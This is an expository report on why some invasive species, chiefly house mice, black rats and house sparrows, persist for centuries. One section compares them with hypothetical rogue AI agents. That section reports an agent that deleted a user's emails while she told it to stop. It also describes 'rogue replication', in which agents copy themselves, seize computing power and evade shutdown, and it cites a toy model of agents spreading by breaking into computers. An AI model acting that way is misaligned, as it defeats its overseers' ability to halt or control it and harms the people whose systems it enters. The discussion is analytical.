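# Why some invasive species last for centuries, and whether rogue AI agents would

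## Lasting and collapsing invaders

An introduced species is one that people have carried, on purpose or by accident, outside its native range. Many introduced species die out soon after they arrive. Others multiply until they become pests and then collapse. A few, such as house mice, rats and house sparrows, have lived alongside people for centuries or even millennia. Ecologists have studied the early stages of invasions far more closely than the later ones, so they understand much better why introduced species become established than why some persist.

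Musseau, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues (2024) point out in *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* that some definitions of "invasive" require a species to threaten native wildlife, while others require only that it spread. This report uses the second sense, because harm isn't relevant to the question of how long a population lasts.

### From transport to spread

Botanists used to describe an invasion as a series of barriers, and zoologists as a series of stages. In *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (2011), Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues merged the two into one sequence of transport, introduction, establishment and spread. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, uses the same sequence in its glossary entry on *invasion stages*.

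A species must first cross a geographical barrier, usually in a ship, a crate or a cage. Animals that people keep must then escape or be released, while stowaways such as mice are already free. The newcomers must survive and breed until their population can sustain itself, at which point it is called established. If the population spreads, it must establish itself again in each new place, where conditions tend to be less and less like those at the landing site. A species can fail at any of these stages, and it can also fail in a place and later succeed there, as starlings did in New York.

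Founding groups are usually small, so bad luck can wipe them out. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* (Capellini, Baker and colleagues, 2015) lists the dangers: a chance shortage of one sex, an unusually bad season, inbreeding, and in some species the Allee effect, in which animals survive or breed less well when few others are around. This is why introduction effort (how many individuals people release, how often and in how many places) predicts success so well. Introduction effort also makes it harder to compare species, because people do not choose at random which ones to carry. *Invaders on the Wing* (Clout, 2010), a review of a book on introduced birds, notes that more than half of all known bird introductions come from five families, which contain under 15% of living bird species.

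Two quantities describe what happens to a population that survives its arrival. The growth rate, *r*, is births minus deaths per individual over some period, such as a year, when the population is small and resources are plentiful. The carrying capacity, *K*, is the number of individuals that the available resources can support. In the textbook case, a small population grows faster and faster as its young become parents. Then food or nest sites run short, and growth slows to zero near *K*.

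When a population has good years and bad ones, its long-term growth depends on the product of its yearly multipliers, not their simple average. Suppose a population doubles in every good year and loses 60% in every bad year, and that the two alternate. Its multipliers, 2 and 0.4, average 1.2, which suggests growth, but their product is 0.8, so the population shrinks by a fifth every two years. Blackburn and colleagues make the general point that animals can survive and breed in a new place, yet the population can still fail to establish because its long-term growth rate is negative. The carrying capacity, *K*, also depends on the environment as well as the species. For mice, an open grain store raises it and sealing the grain in a silo lowers it again.

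### Boom and bust

Some invasive populations grow rapidly and then collapse. Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues (2017), in *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions*, reviewed the research on this pattern and separated two forms of it. In a solitary boom-bust, a population climbs rapidly from a low level to a high one, falls rapidly, and then stays far below its peak or disappears. In a recurrent boom-bust, the rise and fall happen at least twice, at regular or irregular intervals. Strayer and colleagues deliberately set no numerical threshold, since a crash takes far longer in a forest than in plankton, and instead ask each study to state its own.

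They describe six causes that are typical of invasions:

- Enemies accumulate: a newcomer often leaves its predators, parasites and diseases behind, and it booms until they catch up or local ones learn to exploit it.
- A later invader displaces an earlier one, as the quagga mussel often does to the zebra mussel, which spreads faster but competes less well.
- Time lags let a fast-growing population overshoot what its surroundings can support, after which it crashes, in extreme cases to nothing.
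- The invader spoils its own habitat, as smooth cordgrass did in the Yangtze estuary, where it trapped sediment until the tides covered it too briefly.
- Genetic problems surface late, when a population with few founders meets a new disease or begins to suffer from inbreeding.
- People poison, trap, hunt or harvest the invader, or bring in its natural enemies.

None of these factors guarantees that an invading population will collapse. In the Hudson River, yearly mortality among zebra mussels rose from 46% to more than 99% over the first twenty years of the invasion, partly because blue crabs had begun to eat more of them. The number of mussels did not fall, because enough young ones settled to replace those that died.

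The evidence on what causes busts is thin. Of the 56 studies that Strayer and colleagues collected, 16 demonstrated a cause, 35 only proposed one, and five gave none. Deliberate control by people is the best-documented cause, but it is not evidence that invaders decline on their own. Some reported busts are not real. A common method measures the drop from the highest recorded count to a later low. When Strayer and colleagues tried it on simulated populations, it often found busts where none existed, especially in noisy data. Ecologists disagree about how common the pattern is. Some call it a minor phenomenon, while others point to severe collapses in many introduced bird populations.

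### Plagues without disappearance

It is tempting to sort invaders into those that crash and those that stay. The house mouse in Australia does both.

Gabriel, Stevens and colleagues (2011), in *Of Mice and ‘Convicts’*, compared DNA from 77 Australian mice with samples from western Europe. The two most widespread lineages in Australia are also the two most widespread in the British Isles, and one of them was absent from the study's Dutch mice. The mice most likely came with British settlers, whose first fleet landed in January 1788, although Dutch ships had been visiting the coast since the early 1600s. Southeast Asian traders had probably visited for centuries before the British settled, but the house mice of that region, a different subspecies, do not seem to have established themselves. Gabriel and colleagues suspect that too few of these mice arrived.

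The mice have since become notorious for plagues. *Multiple ecological processes underpin the eruptive dynamics of small mammals* (Brown, Arthur and colleagues, 2020) reports that they usually number fewer than 50 per hectare in the grain belt of the south-east, but occasionally pass 800 per hectare over thousands of square kilometres. *The New South Wales Mouse Plague 2020-2021* describes increases from 5 mice per hectare to well over 1,000 within 12 to 18 months. In some outbreaks numbers then drop quickly in autumn and stay low through the next summer, while in others they decline more slowly and climb again in spring, which gives farmers a second year of damage.

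Nobody can yet deliberately cause a mouse plague. Brown and colleagues tried adding food, water and protective cover, in every combination, along 16 stretches of fence on a farm in Victoria. Extra food doubled the number of mice, and water and cover helped them breed, but no plague followed. They concluded that all three are necessary for a plague but not sufficient.

Mouse plagues have nonetheless kept coming since the 1800s. Records show one every four or five years across Australia, while *A multi-dimensional assessment of the 2021 mouse plague in New South Wales* gives an interval of five to ten years for farming regions, mainly in the south-east. Mice were again destroying crops and overrunning houses in June 2026, according to *Mäuseplage setzt Australiens Bauern zu* (2026), a report in the Austrian newspaper Heute.

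The mouse population has probably persisted on the continent for more than two centuries, despite repeated and extreme booms and busts. A fall from 1,000 mice per hectare to 5 is a loss of 99.5%. But even at 5 per hectare, a thousand square kilometres of farmland (100,000 hectares) still holds half a million mice, so the species is nowhere near extinction.

In this report, a lasting population is one that has stayed in a region for at least a century without dying out there, however much its numbers vary. Local extinction is the loss of a species from one site, such as a barn, a field or a small island, while regional extinction is its loss from every site in the region, which leaves no neighbouring populations to replace it. A lasting population can suffer local extinctions constantly, as long as animals from other sites recolonise the empty ones. Small mammals do move in when conditions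 improve. Brown and colleagues cite an analysis of 148 experiments in which extra food raised population density by half, mainly through immigration.

An isolated population is therefore in more danger than one of the same size with neighbours. Strayer and colleagues suggest that islands and lakes may be especially prone to boom-bust, partly because animals there cannot easily leave a crowded population or join a depleted one. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

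### One lifespan is not a century

The obvious way to learn which traits make invaders last would be to compare many species that lasted with many that didn't. Ecologists have made similar comparisons on a large scale, but they measured success by something other than how long the invaders lasted.

Capellini and colleagues assembled records for 232 introduced mammal species and counted a species as established if at least one introduced population had persisted for as long as the species' maximum lifespan, which for a mouse is a few years. A species could therefore pass even if that population vanished the following year and every other attempt to introduce it had failed. Allen, Street and Capellini (2017), in *Fast life history traits promote invasion success in amphibians and reptiles*, applied the same test to those two groups, but also required that nobody had released more individuals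 in the meantime. *Distance to native climatic niche margins explains establishment success of alien mammals* uses a looser test with no minimum period, counting a mammal population as established if the historical sources explicitly describe it as established or expanding.

These choices are sensible for the researchers' question. Once a full lifespan has passed, the founders are dead and the animals present must have been born there. One success is enough to show that a species can establish, because failures elsewhere often come down to poor habitat or too few founders. But the test measures only this potential. Capellini and colleagues warn that a trait which helps at one stage of an invasion may be irrelevant or even harmful at the next. Lasting for centuries is in effect a further stage, which their data do not cover. Their finding that prolific mammals establish and spread more readily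 therefore applies to the opening years.

Most population counts are too short to fill the gap. Of 54 boom-bust studies whose length Strayer and colleagues could determine, 32 covered twenty years or less and only three covered more than eighty. Evidence for longer periods has to come from old bones, museum specimens, written records and DNA. This evidence is patchy and probably richest for animals that lived close to people, which could exaggerate the importance of living near people.

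### Three candidate traits

House mice, rats and house sparrows have three obvious things in common. Each could plausibly explain why these species have lasted, but could also make them less likely to last.

Lasting invaders depend on people to some degree. People supply food and shelter in nearly every climate, and carry animals to new places and back to places where the animals have died out. But this dependence exposes the invaders to whatever happens to the people, and the black rat's decline in Europe after the fall of Rome suggests that the harm can be severe. Lasting invaders are also generalists. They can use many foods, habitats or conditions, so losing any one of these need not wipe them out, though a broad diet is little protection against a new disease or a stronger competitor. Finally, they breed fast. Fast growth gets a founding group through the dangerous early period and rebuilds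 a population after a crash. It also makes crashes more likely, because the fastest-growing populations are the most prone to overshoot what their environment can support.

A list of traits drawn only from survivors is weak evidence of why they lasted. If species with the same three traits have died out just as often, the traits don't explain survival, so the failures deserve as much attention as the successes.

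### Rogue AI agents

The same question now comes up about software. An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that pursues a task over many steps and uses other software. A rogue AI agent is one that pursues a goal without the authorisation or effective control of any person or organisation.

This definition depends on control, whether or not the agent does harm. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio instead defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. An agent that quietly kept itself running on forgotten servers would be rogue under the first definition but might not be under Bengio's. Journalists use the word more loosely, for single incidents. Fortune (2026) applied it to an agent that deleted the emails of an AI safety director at Meta in bulk while she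 repeatedly told it to stop. That was a failure of control over one agent, not a population. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for agents that copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown, forming a self-sustaining population that outlives its original task. No one has observed such a population.

People compare these hypothetical agents with invasive species partly because both populations grow only when additions outpace losses. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) applies a population growth equation to agents that break into computers and start further agents there. If each agent's attempt succeeds one time in ten and a success adds two agents, the population grows only while defenders and expired accounts remove fewer than 20% of the agents in the time an attempt takes. If agents work better in larger groups,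 the equation produces a strong Allee effect, in which the population shrinks below a critical size and grows above it. The other reason for the comparison is evolution. AI systems that reproduced with inherited variation, known as evolvable AI, would be subject to natural selection. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their warning about such systems against a critic who accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but thinks it is further off than they do. The technology press has made the comparison too, in TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory. It assumes that computing power never runs short, so it has no carrying capacity, and like the studies of mammals and reptiles, it describes how a population might take off but not how long it would last.

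## How mice, rats and sparrows came to depend on people

Dependence on people, the first of the three traits, varies in degree. A blackbird nesting in a garden benefits from the people nearby but could live in a wood, while a colony of mice in a grain store on a cold island might not survive a winter without people. Biologists have several terms for these relationships and have often used them loosely.

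### Who counts as a commensal

"Commensal" literally means sharing a table. Ecologists traditionally use it for a relationship in which one species benefits and the other is unaffected, a description that fits poorly with animals that eat crops and carry disease. In *Understanding human-commensalism through an ecological and evolutionary framework*, Fawthrop, Cerca and colleagues define a human-commensal population more strictly, using two conditions. The population must depend on resources that people provide, generation after generation, so that it would die out or shrink substantially without them. It must also differ genetically from the ancestral population that did not live with people. The definition applies to populations rather than whole species, since a species can vary in how closely it lives with people. Tree sparrows, for instance, do so closely in East Asia but much less so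 in western Europe.

A synanthropic population lives among people and benefits from them but could persist without them, so it fails the first condition for commensalism. Domesticated animals differ from commensals such as house mice because people choose which individuals breed. Parasites are harder to distinguish from commensals. Fawthrop and colleagues require that a commensal's effect on people's survival and reproduction, good or bad, be small compared with what the animal gains. They also exclude animals that use the human body itself as their resource, yet they give the bed bug, which feeds on human blood, as an example of a human-commensal.

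Hulme-Beaman, Dobney and colleagues, in *An Ecological and Evolutionary Framework for Commensalism in Anthropogenic Environments*, had earlier proposed the word "anthrodependent" for animals that rely on resources people provide, whether or not they harm people. The term doesn't require the animals to be genetically different or to live indoors, so it covers farmland rats that travel three to six kilometres a night to feed at a rubbish tip. Of Fawthrop and colleagues' two conditions, dependence matters more than genetic difference for how long a population lasts. Genetic difference is still useful evidence, because it suggests that the population has adapted to life with people and may find it harder to return to living without them.

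The house sparrow meets both conditions. It lives almost exclusively near people, some of its populations have died out where people were absent, and its genome differs from that of a wild relative. The barn swallow is a less obvious case because it nests on buildings but probably doesn't eat food that people provide. Fawthrop and colleagues still count it, because dependence on one resource is enough, and they cite genomic research on its adaptation to human surroundings. American black bears that raid bins don't qualify, because the bear population doesn't need rubbish to persist.

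The definition's one weakness for this report is that it treats a population as equally dependent whether it would vanish without people or merely shrink. This difference decides whether a population lasts, and Fawthrop and colleagues list it as an open question.

### Mice in the first villages

House mice moved in with people before anyone farmed. Weissbrod, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *Origins of house mice in ecological niches created by settled hunter-gatherers*, worked this out from fossil mouse teeth found in the Levant, the region at the eastern end of the Mediterranean. According to Science News' *How the house mouse tamed itself*, they had 372 teeth, between 11,000 and 200,000 years old, from five archaeological sites. The team measured small differences in the shape of the molars, the largest of which are only about a millimetre long, to distinguish the house mouse from the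 short-tailed *Mus macedonicus*, a very similar species that is warier of people.

The Natufians were hunter-gatherers who lived in the Levant between about 15,000 and 11,000 years ago and built small stone settlements. They lived in a settlement for a season or two at a time and often returned to it. While they stayed put, house mice dominated the settlements and short-tailed mice nearly disappeared from them. Around 12,000 years ago the climate turned colder and drier, the Natufians moved more often, and the short-tailed mice returned for roughly a thousand years.

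Accounts differ on how complete this reversal was. Weissbrod and colleagues write that the wild mice outcompeted the house mice when people became more mobile. *Mouse in the house tells tale of human settlement*, a Washington University in St. Louis press statement about the research, instead describes a balance between the two species. In both accounts, house mice lost their dominance when people stopped staying in one place.

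The teeth alone can't establish that settlement was the cause, because the climate changed at the same time as people's habits and could have favoured one mouse over the other directly. So Weissbrod went to southern Kenya, where Maasai cattle herders move with the seasons but use the same settlements repeatedly, and caught 192 live spiny mice of two closely related species. One of them, *Acomys ignitus*, made up 87% of the catch inside Maasai homes but only 45% away from the settlements. Both sets of traps were in one region, so a difference in climate can't easily explain the gap.

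*Humans 'Domesticated' Mice 15,000 Years Ago* (Bittel, 2017) reports a similar split at the Natufian site of Ain Mallaha, in the Jordan Valley, with 80% house mice and 20% short-tailed mice. The resemblance is suggestive but deserves little weight, because the Kenyan mice belong to a different genus on a different continent, and Weissbrod told Science News that the Maasai are "nothing like ancient hunter-gatherers" except in a few specific respects. The Kenyan work is useful for the contrast it found between the homes and the land around them.

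Both the Natufian and the Kenyan results suggest that mice could move in with people without large stores of grain to raid, contrary to an older view that they came only once farmers had such stores. The Natufians kept at most small stores of wild barley, wheat and nuts, and Scientific American's *Of Mice and Men* notes that the Maasai store little grain either. Researchers can still only guess why house mice in particular did so well. Weissbrod suggests that they had a more flexible diet and less fear of people, and a longer tail may also have helped them climb and escape.

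### From villages to ships

In *Tracking the Near Eastern origins and European dispersal*, Cucchi, Papayianni and colleagues (2020) identified 829 mouse remains, again mainly by the shape of the molars. The remains came from 43 sites across south-western Asia and south-eastern Europe and were 40,000 to 3,000 years old. The team tried to check 85 specimens with DNA and radiocarbon dating, but only 15 yielded usable DNA and only 17 yielded a date.

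The oldest house mice in the team's collection come from two caves in Iran, where birds of prey probably dropped them long before anyone settled there, so house mice could live without people. Before farming, house mice in the Levant appear only at the largest and longest-lasting Natufian settlements, while smaller and briefer camps have only the wild short-tailed mouse. From about 12,000 years ago, house mice appear at every early farming site the team sampled in the Near East and Cyprus. The biggest villages grew from under two hectares to more than ten, and people began to store grain in bulk.

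Cucchi and colleagues believe that this was when the house mouse became dependent on people, rather than just doing well near them. If so, dependence came some three thousand years after the first association. Their reading is reasonable, but a tooth can only show which mouse was present at a site, not whether that mouse could have lived anywhere else.

The mice also began to cross water, and had probably reached Cyprus by about 10,800 years ago. The evidence for that date is a single identified molar from the floor of a communal building, along with 41 other mouse remains and some gnawed pig bones. Later layers contain many house mice, so they clearly established themselves. Cyprus already had its own species of mouse, which still lives there.

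House mice took far longer to spread to Europe. Farmers brought crops and livestock to Greece thousands of years before house mice arrived, and all ten of the mouse samples from early farming sites there belong to the wild species. An eastern subspecies of house mouse reached Romania and Serbia about 6,500 years ago. The western subspecies, which came from the Levant, reached the Aegean only about 4,000 years ago, when Bronze Age towns were trading by sea. Archaeologists found a mouse's jaw in the cargo of a ship that sank off southern Turkey in this period.

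Ten samples are not many for proving that house mice were absent, but Cucchi and colleagues plausibly explain why they might have been. Early Greek villages were small and had no communal grain stores, and local wild mice already occupied the niche around people's homes. There was also too little traffic from the Near East to replace any house mice that died out. Bronze Age trade and towns changed both conditions at once, so we can't tell from this episode whether trade or towns mattered more.

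European ships later carried the western house mouse to Africa, Australia and the Americas. *Genetic structure and demographic history of house mice in western Europe*, a study of whole genomes, dates this spread to the last several centuries. Outside their original range, house mice tend to live only where people do. *Pests or prey* describes many young mice among the remains in rubbish heaps at a Norse settlement in Orkney, a sign that mice were nesting inside the settlement. But in New Zealand, where house mice have few natural competitors, their reliance on people varies from one population to another.

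### The house sparrow and its wild relative

Unlike the house mouse, the house sparrow can be compared with a closely related lineage that still lives without people. These bactrianus sparrows migrate, eat the seeds of wild grasses and are cautious around humans, according to Audubon's *How the House Sparrow Conquered the World Is Encoded in Its Genes*.

Geneticists sequenced the whole genomes of 120 sparrows from three Eurasian species, including three populations of Bactrianus sparrows, and modelled which population histories could have produced their genetic differences. In the best-supported history, the house sparrow and the Bactrianus sparrow separated about 11,000 years ago, near the start of farming in the Near East. House sparrows multiplied about 6,000 years ago, as farming spread. Earlier work with fewer genetic markers had found no division between the two main groups of house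 sparrow subspecies, which suggests that the birds began living with people once and then spread, rather than two groups doing so independently.

The same geneticists looked for genes that might have helped house sparrows to live on farms. When natural selection strongly favours a new variant, the variant spreads so fast that it carries neighbouring DNA with it, leaving an unusually uniform stretch of genome. The team searched for such stretches in house sparrows but not in Bactrianus birds. The strongest candidate includes *COL11A*, which regulates skull growth, and *AMY2A*, which belongs to a family of genes for amylase, an enzyme that digests starch. Other researchers have linked amylase genes to starchy diets in humans and dogs.

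Audubon goes too far in linking the sparrow's worldwide success to this pair of genes, although a sturdier skull and better digestion of starch would plausibly help a bird that lives on grain. The two genes sit in the same region of the genome, so selection on one could have carried the other along. The Bactrianus sparrow is also only a stand-in for the house sparrow's ancestor, and it has had 11,000 years to change too. The genomes do show that house sparrows differ from their nearest wild relatives, and that some of the difference probably comes from adapting to people. That is enough to satisfy the second half of Fawthrop and colleagues' definition.

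### Rats from several parts of Asia

Aplin, Suzuki and colleagues (2011) conclude in *Multiple Geographic Origins of Commensalism and Complex Dispersal History of Black Rats* that black rats began living with people several times, in widely separated places. They compared a gene that rats inherit only from their mothers in 165 black rats from 32 countries. The rats fell into four lineages, native to different parts of southern and eastern Asia. Rats of several lineages now live with people, but the lineages began to diverge roughly a million years ago, long before people lived in villages.

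One of these lineages, from India, produced most of the rats that later travelled the world by ship. Its descendants reached the Middle East and spread separately from there to Madagascar and Europe. European ships then took them to the Americas, Australia and many Pacific islands. The dates are much less certain than the route. By Aplin and colleagues' minimum estimate, the ship-rat population began to expand about 4,000 years ago, but this depends on the mutation rate they assume for the gene. Fawthrop and colleagues mention two major expansions into temperate Europe, one in Roman times and one in medieval times.

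People deliberately took the Pacific rat to islands across the Pacific. The brown rat came from eastern Asia and later replaced the black rat in much of Europe.

House mice may also have started living alongside people more than once. Cucchi and colleagues think it could have happened separately in the northern and southern Levant, and the eastern subspecies probably did so independently when farming reached the steppes north of the Black Sea. Permanent settlements seem to create a niche that some animal will fill, though the first to fill it may not keep it. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues point out that some other small mammals, including shrews, lived as commensals in ancient settlements until house mice and other modern commensals displaced them.

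### What people provide

People can help a population last by feeding it, sheltering it, moving it around and building it more places to live.

Food is the most obvious benefit of living near people, but researchers disagree about how reliable it is. *How being synanthropic affects the gut bacteriome and mycobiome*, a comparison of two mouse species, lists a more predictable food supply among the advantages. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues think this is often wrong. A harvest moves the grain out of the fields within days, and the owner may then sell it or lose it in a war. Stores even out the food supply across the seasons for their owners, but a mouse with a small territory may have a full barn one month and an empty one the next. Towns produce waste all year (New Yorkers each drop about 2.6 kilograms of food litter in the streets per year), but a new building or a change in rubbish collection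 can suddenly remove a local supply.

An unsteady food supply can still make a large difference if it is available in the worst season. The population described earlier, which doubles in good years but loses 60% in bad ones, shrinks over time. If leftover grain cut the loss in bad years to 40%, even without adding anything in good years, the population would instead grow by a fifth every two years (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

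Shelter works in a similar way, by making bad winters less deadly and keeping some predators out. It can also let a species live in climates it otherwise couldn't survive. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues give the example of the black rat, a tropical animal that survives in northern Europe only because it can live in buildings. House sparrows likewise breed in cities north of the Arctic Circle. But living in buildings also makes an animal easier for people to kill and more exposed to infections from people and the other animals they attract.

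After people have carried a species to a new place, later arrivals can replace a colony that has died out or bring fresh genes to one that has become inbred. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues expect more exchange of genes between commensal populations connected by human transport than between similar populations in the wild. But a steady flow of newcomers can also hide a population's inability to sustain itself. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues describe groups of feral dogs that keep up their numbers only because new strays join them. Such a group might last a century without ever becoming an established population, and it would disappear soon after people stopped losing or abandoning their dogs.

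New habitat matters over longer periods. A growing village can support more mice, and as the number of villages grows, it becomes less likely that every colony will die out at once. This may be why the house mouse, which already lived with hunter-gatherers, did so much better after farming began. Growth also changes the habitat, so an animal may lose its habitat in a town that is still expanding. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues note that a shift from timber to concrete favours different rodents, since black rats climb, brown rats burrow and house mice squeeze into crevices.

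### Is it only transport?

Animals that live with people also travel with them, so they get more chances to invade than other species do. They might succeed more often for that reason alone, rather than because people give them food and shelter.

Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer addressed this problem in *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America* (2006). Their data covered all 2,362 species of freshwater fish, birds and mammals native to either continent. They asked which species people had introduced to the other continent, which of those had become established, and which had then spread. They tested 20 factors, including introduction effort, hunting, diet, body size and "human affiliation", meaning that a species was a domestic animal, a pet or a commensal.

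Introduction effort and human affiliation were the two strongest predictors across all the animal groups and stages. Affiliation remained important when Jeschke and Strayer accounted for the overlap between factors. They concluded that it probably helps invaders in some way beyond getting them introduced more often. The effect of hunting varied by stage. People were much more likely to introduce game animals than other species, but those animals tended to do worse after they arrived.

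The result is good evidence, with some reservations. Pets and livestock are not commensals in Fawthrop and colleagues' sense, so an advantage they enjoy need not extend to mice and rats. Records also probably understate introduction effort most for stowaways, because someone may write down how many pheasants they released, but nobody counts the mice that walk off a ship. Some of the apparent effect of affiliation could therefore be unrecorded transport. Jeschke and Strayer also studied establishment and spread, not survival over centuries.

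Living with people can evidently help an animal even when people don't transport it. House mice and short-tailed mice both already lived in the Natufians' region, so transport explains almost none of the advantage that house mice gained over short-tailed mice where people stayed. That advantage lasted only until people moved on. The Kenyan mice show the same kind of advantage between places a short walk apart.

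## What happens when human support is withdrawn

The simplest way to test whether a population depends on people is to remove the resources people provide. Fawthrop and colleagues base their definition of a human-commensal population on this test. They expect that whether the population goes extinct or only declines will depend on the type and number of resources it uses. Brown rats, for instance, use several, since they shelter in sewers and abandoned buildings and eat refuse.

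People have many times stopped supporting animals across a whole region, for instance by leaving an island or giving up horses. These cases are imperfect natural experiments, because often several things changed at once and hardly anyone had counted the animals beforehand.

### Two mice on St Kilda

St Kilda is a group of islands in the Atlantic, about 40 miles west of the Outer Hebrides. By 1930 only 36 people still lived there, and they left for good at their own request. They left behind house mice, which died out, and field mice, which are still there.

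It is less clear how long the house mouse survived. Bicknell, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Stable isotopes reveal the importance of seabirds and marine foods*, say only that it became extinct soon after the people left. The University of St Andrews, whose museum holds a specimen, says it survived for eight years. If that is right, the mice kept breeding after the evacuation, because no house mouse lives for eight years. A biologist visiting during those years could have recorded a population that had outlived its founders and met the usual test of establishment, even though it was heading for extinction.

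The two mice make a good comparison because they shared an island and its weather, and lost their human neighbours on the same day. People had probably brought both. Bicknell and colleagues think the field mouse may have arrived more than a thousand years ago, and the Fair Isle Bird Observatory describes research on skeletons suggesting that Vikings accidentally carried field mice from Norway to the Scottish islands. Evidently the field mouse needed people to reach St Kilda but could live there without them.

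Its diet helps to explain why, since it doesn't rely on food from kitchens or grain stores. Bicknell and colleagues trapped 591 field mice at three places on the main island between 2010 and 2012 and took blood from nearly all of them. The proportions of heavy and light carbon and nitrogen atoms in an animal's blood depend on whether its recent food came from the sea or the land. Mice living among the main seabird colonies got much of their food from seabirds, especially in the breeding season, though we can't tell from the blood whether they killed the birds or scavenged them. Mice elsewhere on the island had plants, insects and dead sheep to eat.

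The University of St Andrews attributes the house mouse's extinction to its reliance on human homes for food. The Fair Isle Bird Observatory says field mice may have driven it out, but regards the exact reasons as unknown. House mice can live on cold, remote islands without people. They were the only rodents on uninhabited Antipodes Island, south-east of New Zealand, and *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand* reports a density of 104 per hectare in the thick coastal grass before conservationists eradicated them.

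The two explanations are compatible. Houses and stores may have given house mice a place to live where field mice had no advantage, until the evacuation removed it. Something similar seems to have happened in the Natufian settlements, where the wild short-tailed mouse returned when people began to move around more. The timing leaves little doubt that the people's departure caused the extinction on St Kilda, but it is still unclear whether the last house mice starved or lost out to field mice.

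### Corncockle and clean seed

On St Kilda the house mice lost everything people provided at once. Corncockle, a tall purple-flowered weed, lost one service, and that was enough.

Corncockle grew in Europe's grain fields for thousands of years because farmers sowed it by accident. Its seeds are roughly the size of wheat grains and stay in the seed head until harvest, so farmers threshed them with the crop and planted them with the next year's grain. The plant has almost no other way to persist in a field, since few of its seeds survive in the soil for more than a year or two. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, farmers increasingly cleaned their seed with machines or bought cleaned seed from merchants. They stopped resowing corncockle, and it disappeared from most of the fields of north-western Europe. In Britain it no longer sustains itself as a weed of grain, and most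 corncockles people see there now grew from packets of wildflower seed.

The cause is better established here than for any of the animals, because each step from threshing to a field without corncockle is easy to observe. Chemical weedkillers probably killed some of the remaining plants, but they came into wide use only in the 1940s, when corncockle was already rare. Farmers still grew wheat in the same fields, but corncockle died out as a field weed over large regions because people were no longer carrying it back into the fields.

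### Sparrows after the horse

House sparrows lost a food supply when motor vehicles replaced horses. Horses spilled oats from their nosebags and left undigested grain in their dung, and town sparrows ate both.

Bergtold (1921), in *The English Sparrow (Passer domesticus) and the Motor Vehicle*, tried to document the change in Denver while it was happening. The city's water company supplied 5,904 horses in 1907 and 3,832 in 1917. Street cleaners with push carts, who picked up little except dung, collected about 1.61 cubic yards per block in 1911 (a partly estimated figure) and 0.71 in 1919. Bergtold estimated that at least a thousand sparrows had lived around the court house fifteen years earlier, but recorded no more than 19 there on any of seven visits in October 1919. Sparrows had nearly disappeared from the business district and had declined less in residential areas.

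Bergtold looked for other causes and found no increase in predators, no sign of an epidemic and no shortage of nest sites. The argument is sensible, but the figure of a thousand birds came from memory and the evidence came from one city. Bergtold also suspected that cars were killing sparrows or scaring them off the streets, which would have reduced their numbers just as hunger would.

London has better counts, though not many. Observers in Kensington Gardens recorded 2,603 sparrows in the autumn of 1925, 885 in 1948 and 81 in 1995, according to The Independent. Summers-Smith, in *Decline of the House Sparrow*, blames the first fall on the loss of horses and thinks that numbers had settled at a lower level by the early 1930s. That is plausible, but these counts can't confirm it, because there are none between 1925 and 1948, a period that includes a world war. In both cities the sparrows lost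 what was probably a major food source and declined steeply without dying out.

Later declines had other causes. On British farmland, sparrow numbers fell by about 60% between 1979 and 1995 and then levelled off. Summers-Smith attributes this to changes in farming, including autumn sowing, more use of pesticides and weedkillers, and better grain storage with less spillage. The evidence for this is fairly good. Many other farmland birds declined in the same period, and recoveries of ringed birds suggest that fewer young sparrows were surviving their first year, as one would expect if food had become scarce. The American Ornithological Society's *The Sparrow Question* reports that sparrow numbers across the United Kingdom fell by about half between the 1970s and the 1990s and then stayed roughly stable.

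In city centres the decline went much further, and nobody has settled why. By the early 2000s house sparrows had almost gone from central London, Glasgow, Edinburgh, Dublin and Hamburg, while Manchester, Berlin and Paris had seen no comparable fall. Sparrows in small towns and suburbs declined little, if at all. Summers-Smith rejects several popular explanations because they would apply equally to suburbs. Magpies, for example, had increased in towns generally, and they rarely reach nests in holes. The remaining candidates include cats, a shortage of nest holes, garden pesticides and an additive in unleaded petrol, but Summers-Smith offers these only as ideas to test. *Urban House Sparrow (Passer domesticus) populations decline in North America* (Berigan, Greig and Bonter, 2020) reports falling numbers in North American cities too.

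Summers-Smith also suggests why some city populations collapsed while others only thinned out. House sparrows breed in loose colonies and seem to need the stimulation of neighbours, which makes small colonies prone to the Allee effect. Healthy colonies also used to produce surplus birds that quickly filled vacancies nearby. Shrinking colonies have fewer birds to spare, and as colonies become more scattered, those birds are less likely to find a vacancy, because adults rarely forage more than a kilometre or two from home. In early results from a London study, the decline likewise seemed to depend on both the size of the colonies and how scattered they had become.

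People still lived in all of these cities. A population can lose human support even in a crowded city if the people there change how they travel, build or garden.

### Singapore's empty food centres

Human support was withdrawn for a much shorter time in Singapore, where feral pigeons eat scraps at hawker centres, which are open-sided food halls. From 7 April to 1 June 2020, COVID-19 restrictions stopped people from eating there. *Restricted human activities shift the foraging strategies of feral pigeons (Columba livia)* (2021) found that pigeon numbers fell progressively at the hawker centres and at places where people had fed the birds. The remaining pigeons spent more time foraging and less time resting, which probably reduced their breeding.

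Fawthrop and colleagues put the fall at the food centres at more than 50% and use it as an example of what happens to a dependent population when its food disappears. The counts don't fully support this, because they don't show whether the missing pigeons died or moved. A second study, *Urban bird commensals maintain coexistence under extreme food shortages* (2024), surveyed 63 hawker centres before the pandemic, during two periods of restrictions, and again after the government made diners return their own trays. Pigeon numbers fell significantly, and the remaining pigeons fed more on the grass verges outside. But the surveyor counted only birds inside a centre or within ten metres of it, and the first survey under restrictions began four weeks after they took effect, so the count would have missed any pigeons that had moved to the next street. Pigeons do move when food runs short. *Screening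 of Healthy Feral Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)* reports that a gamekeeper in Zurich noticed them ranging into the countryside during the pandemic, when people dropped less food in the city.

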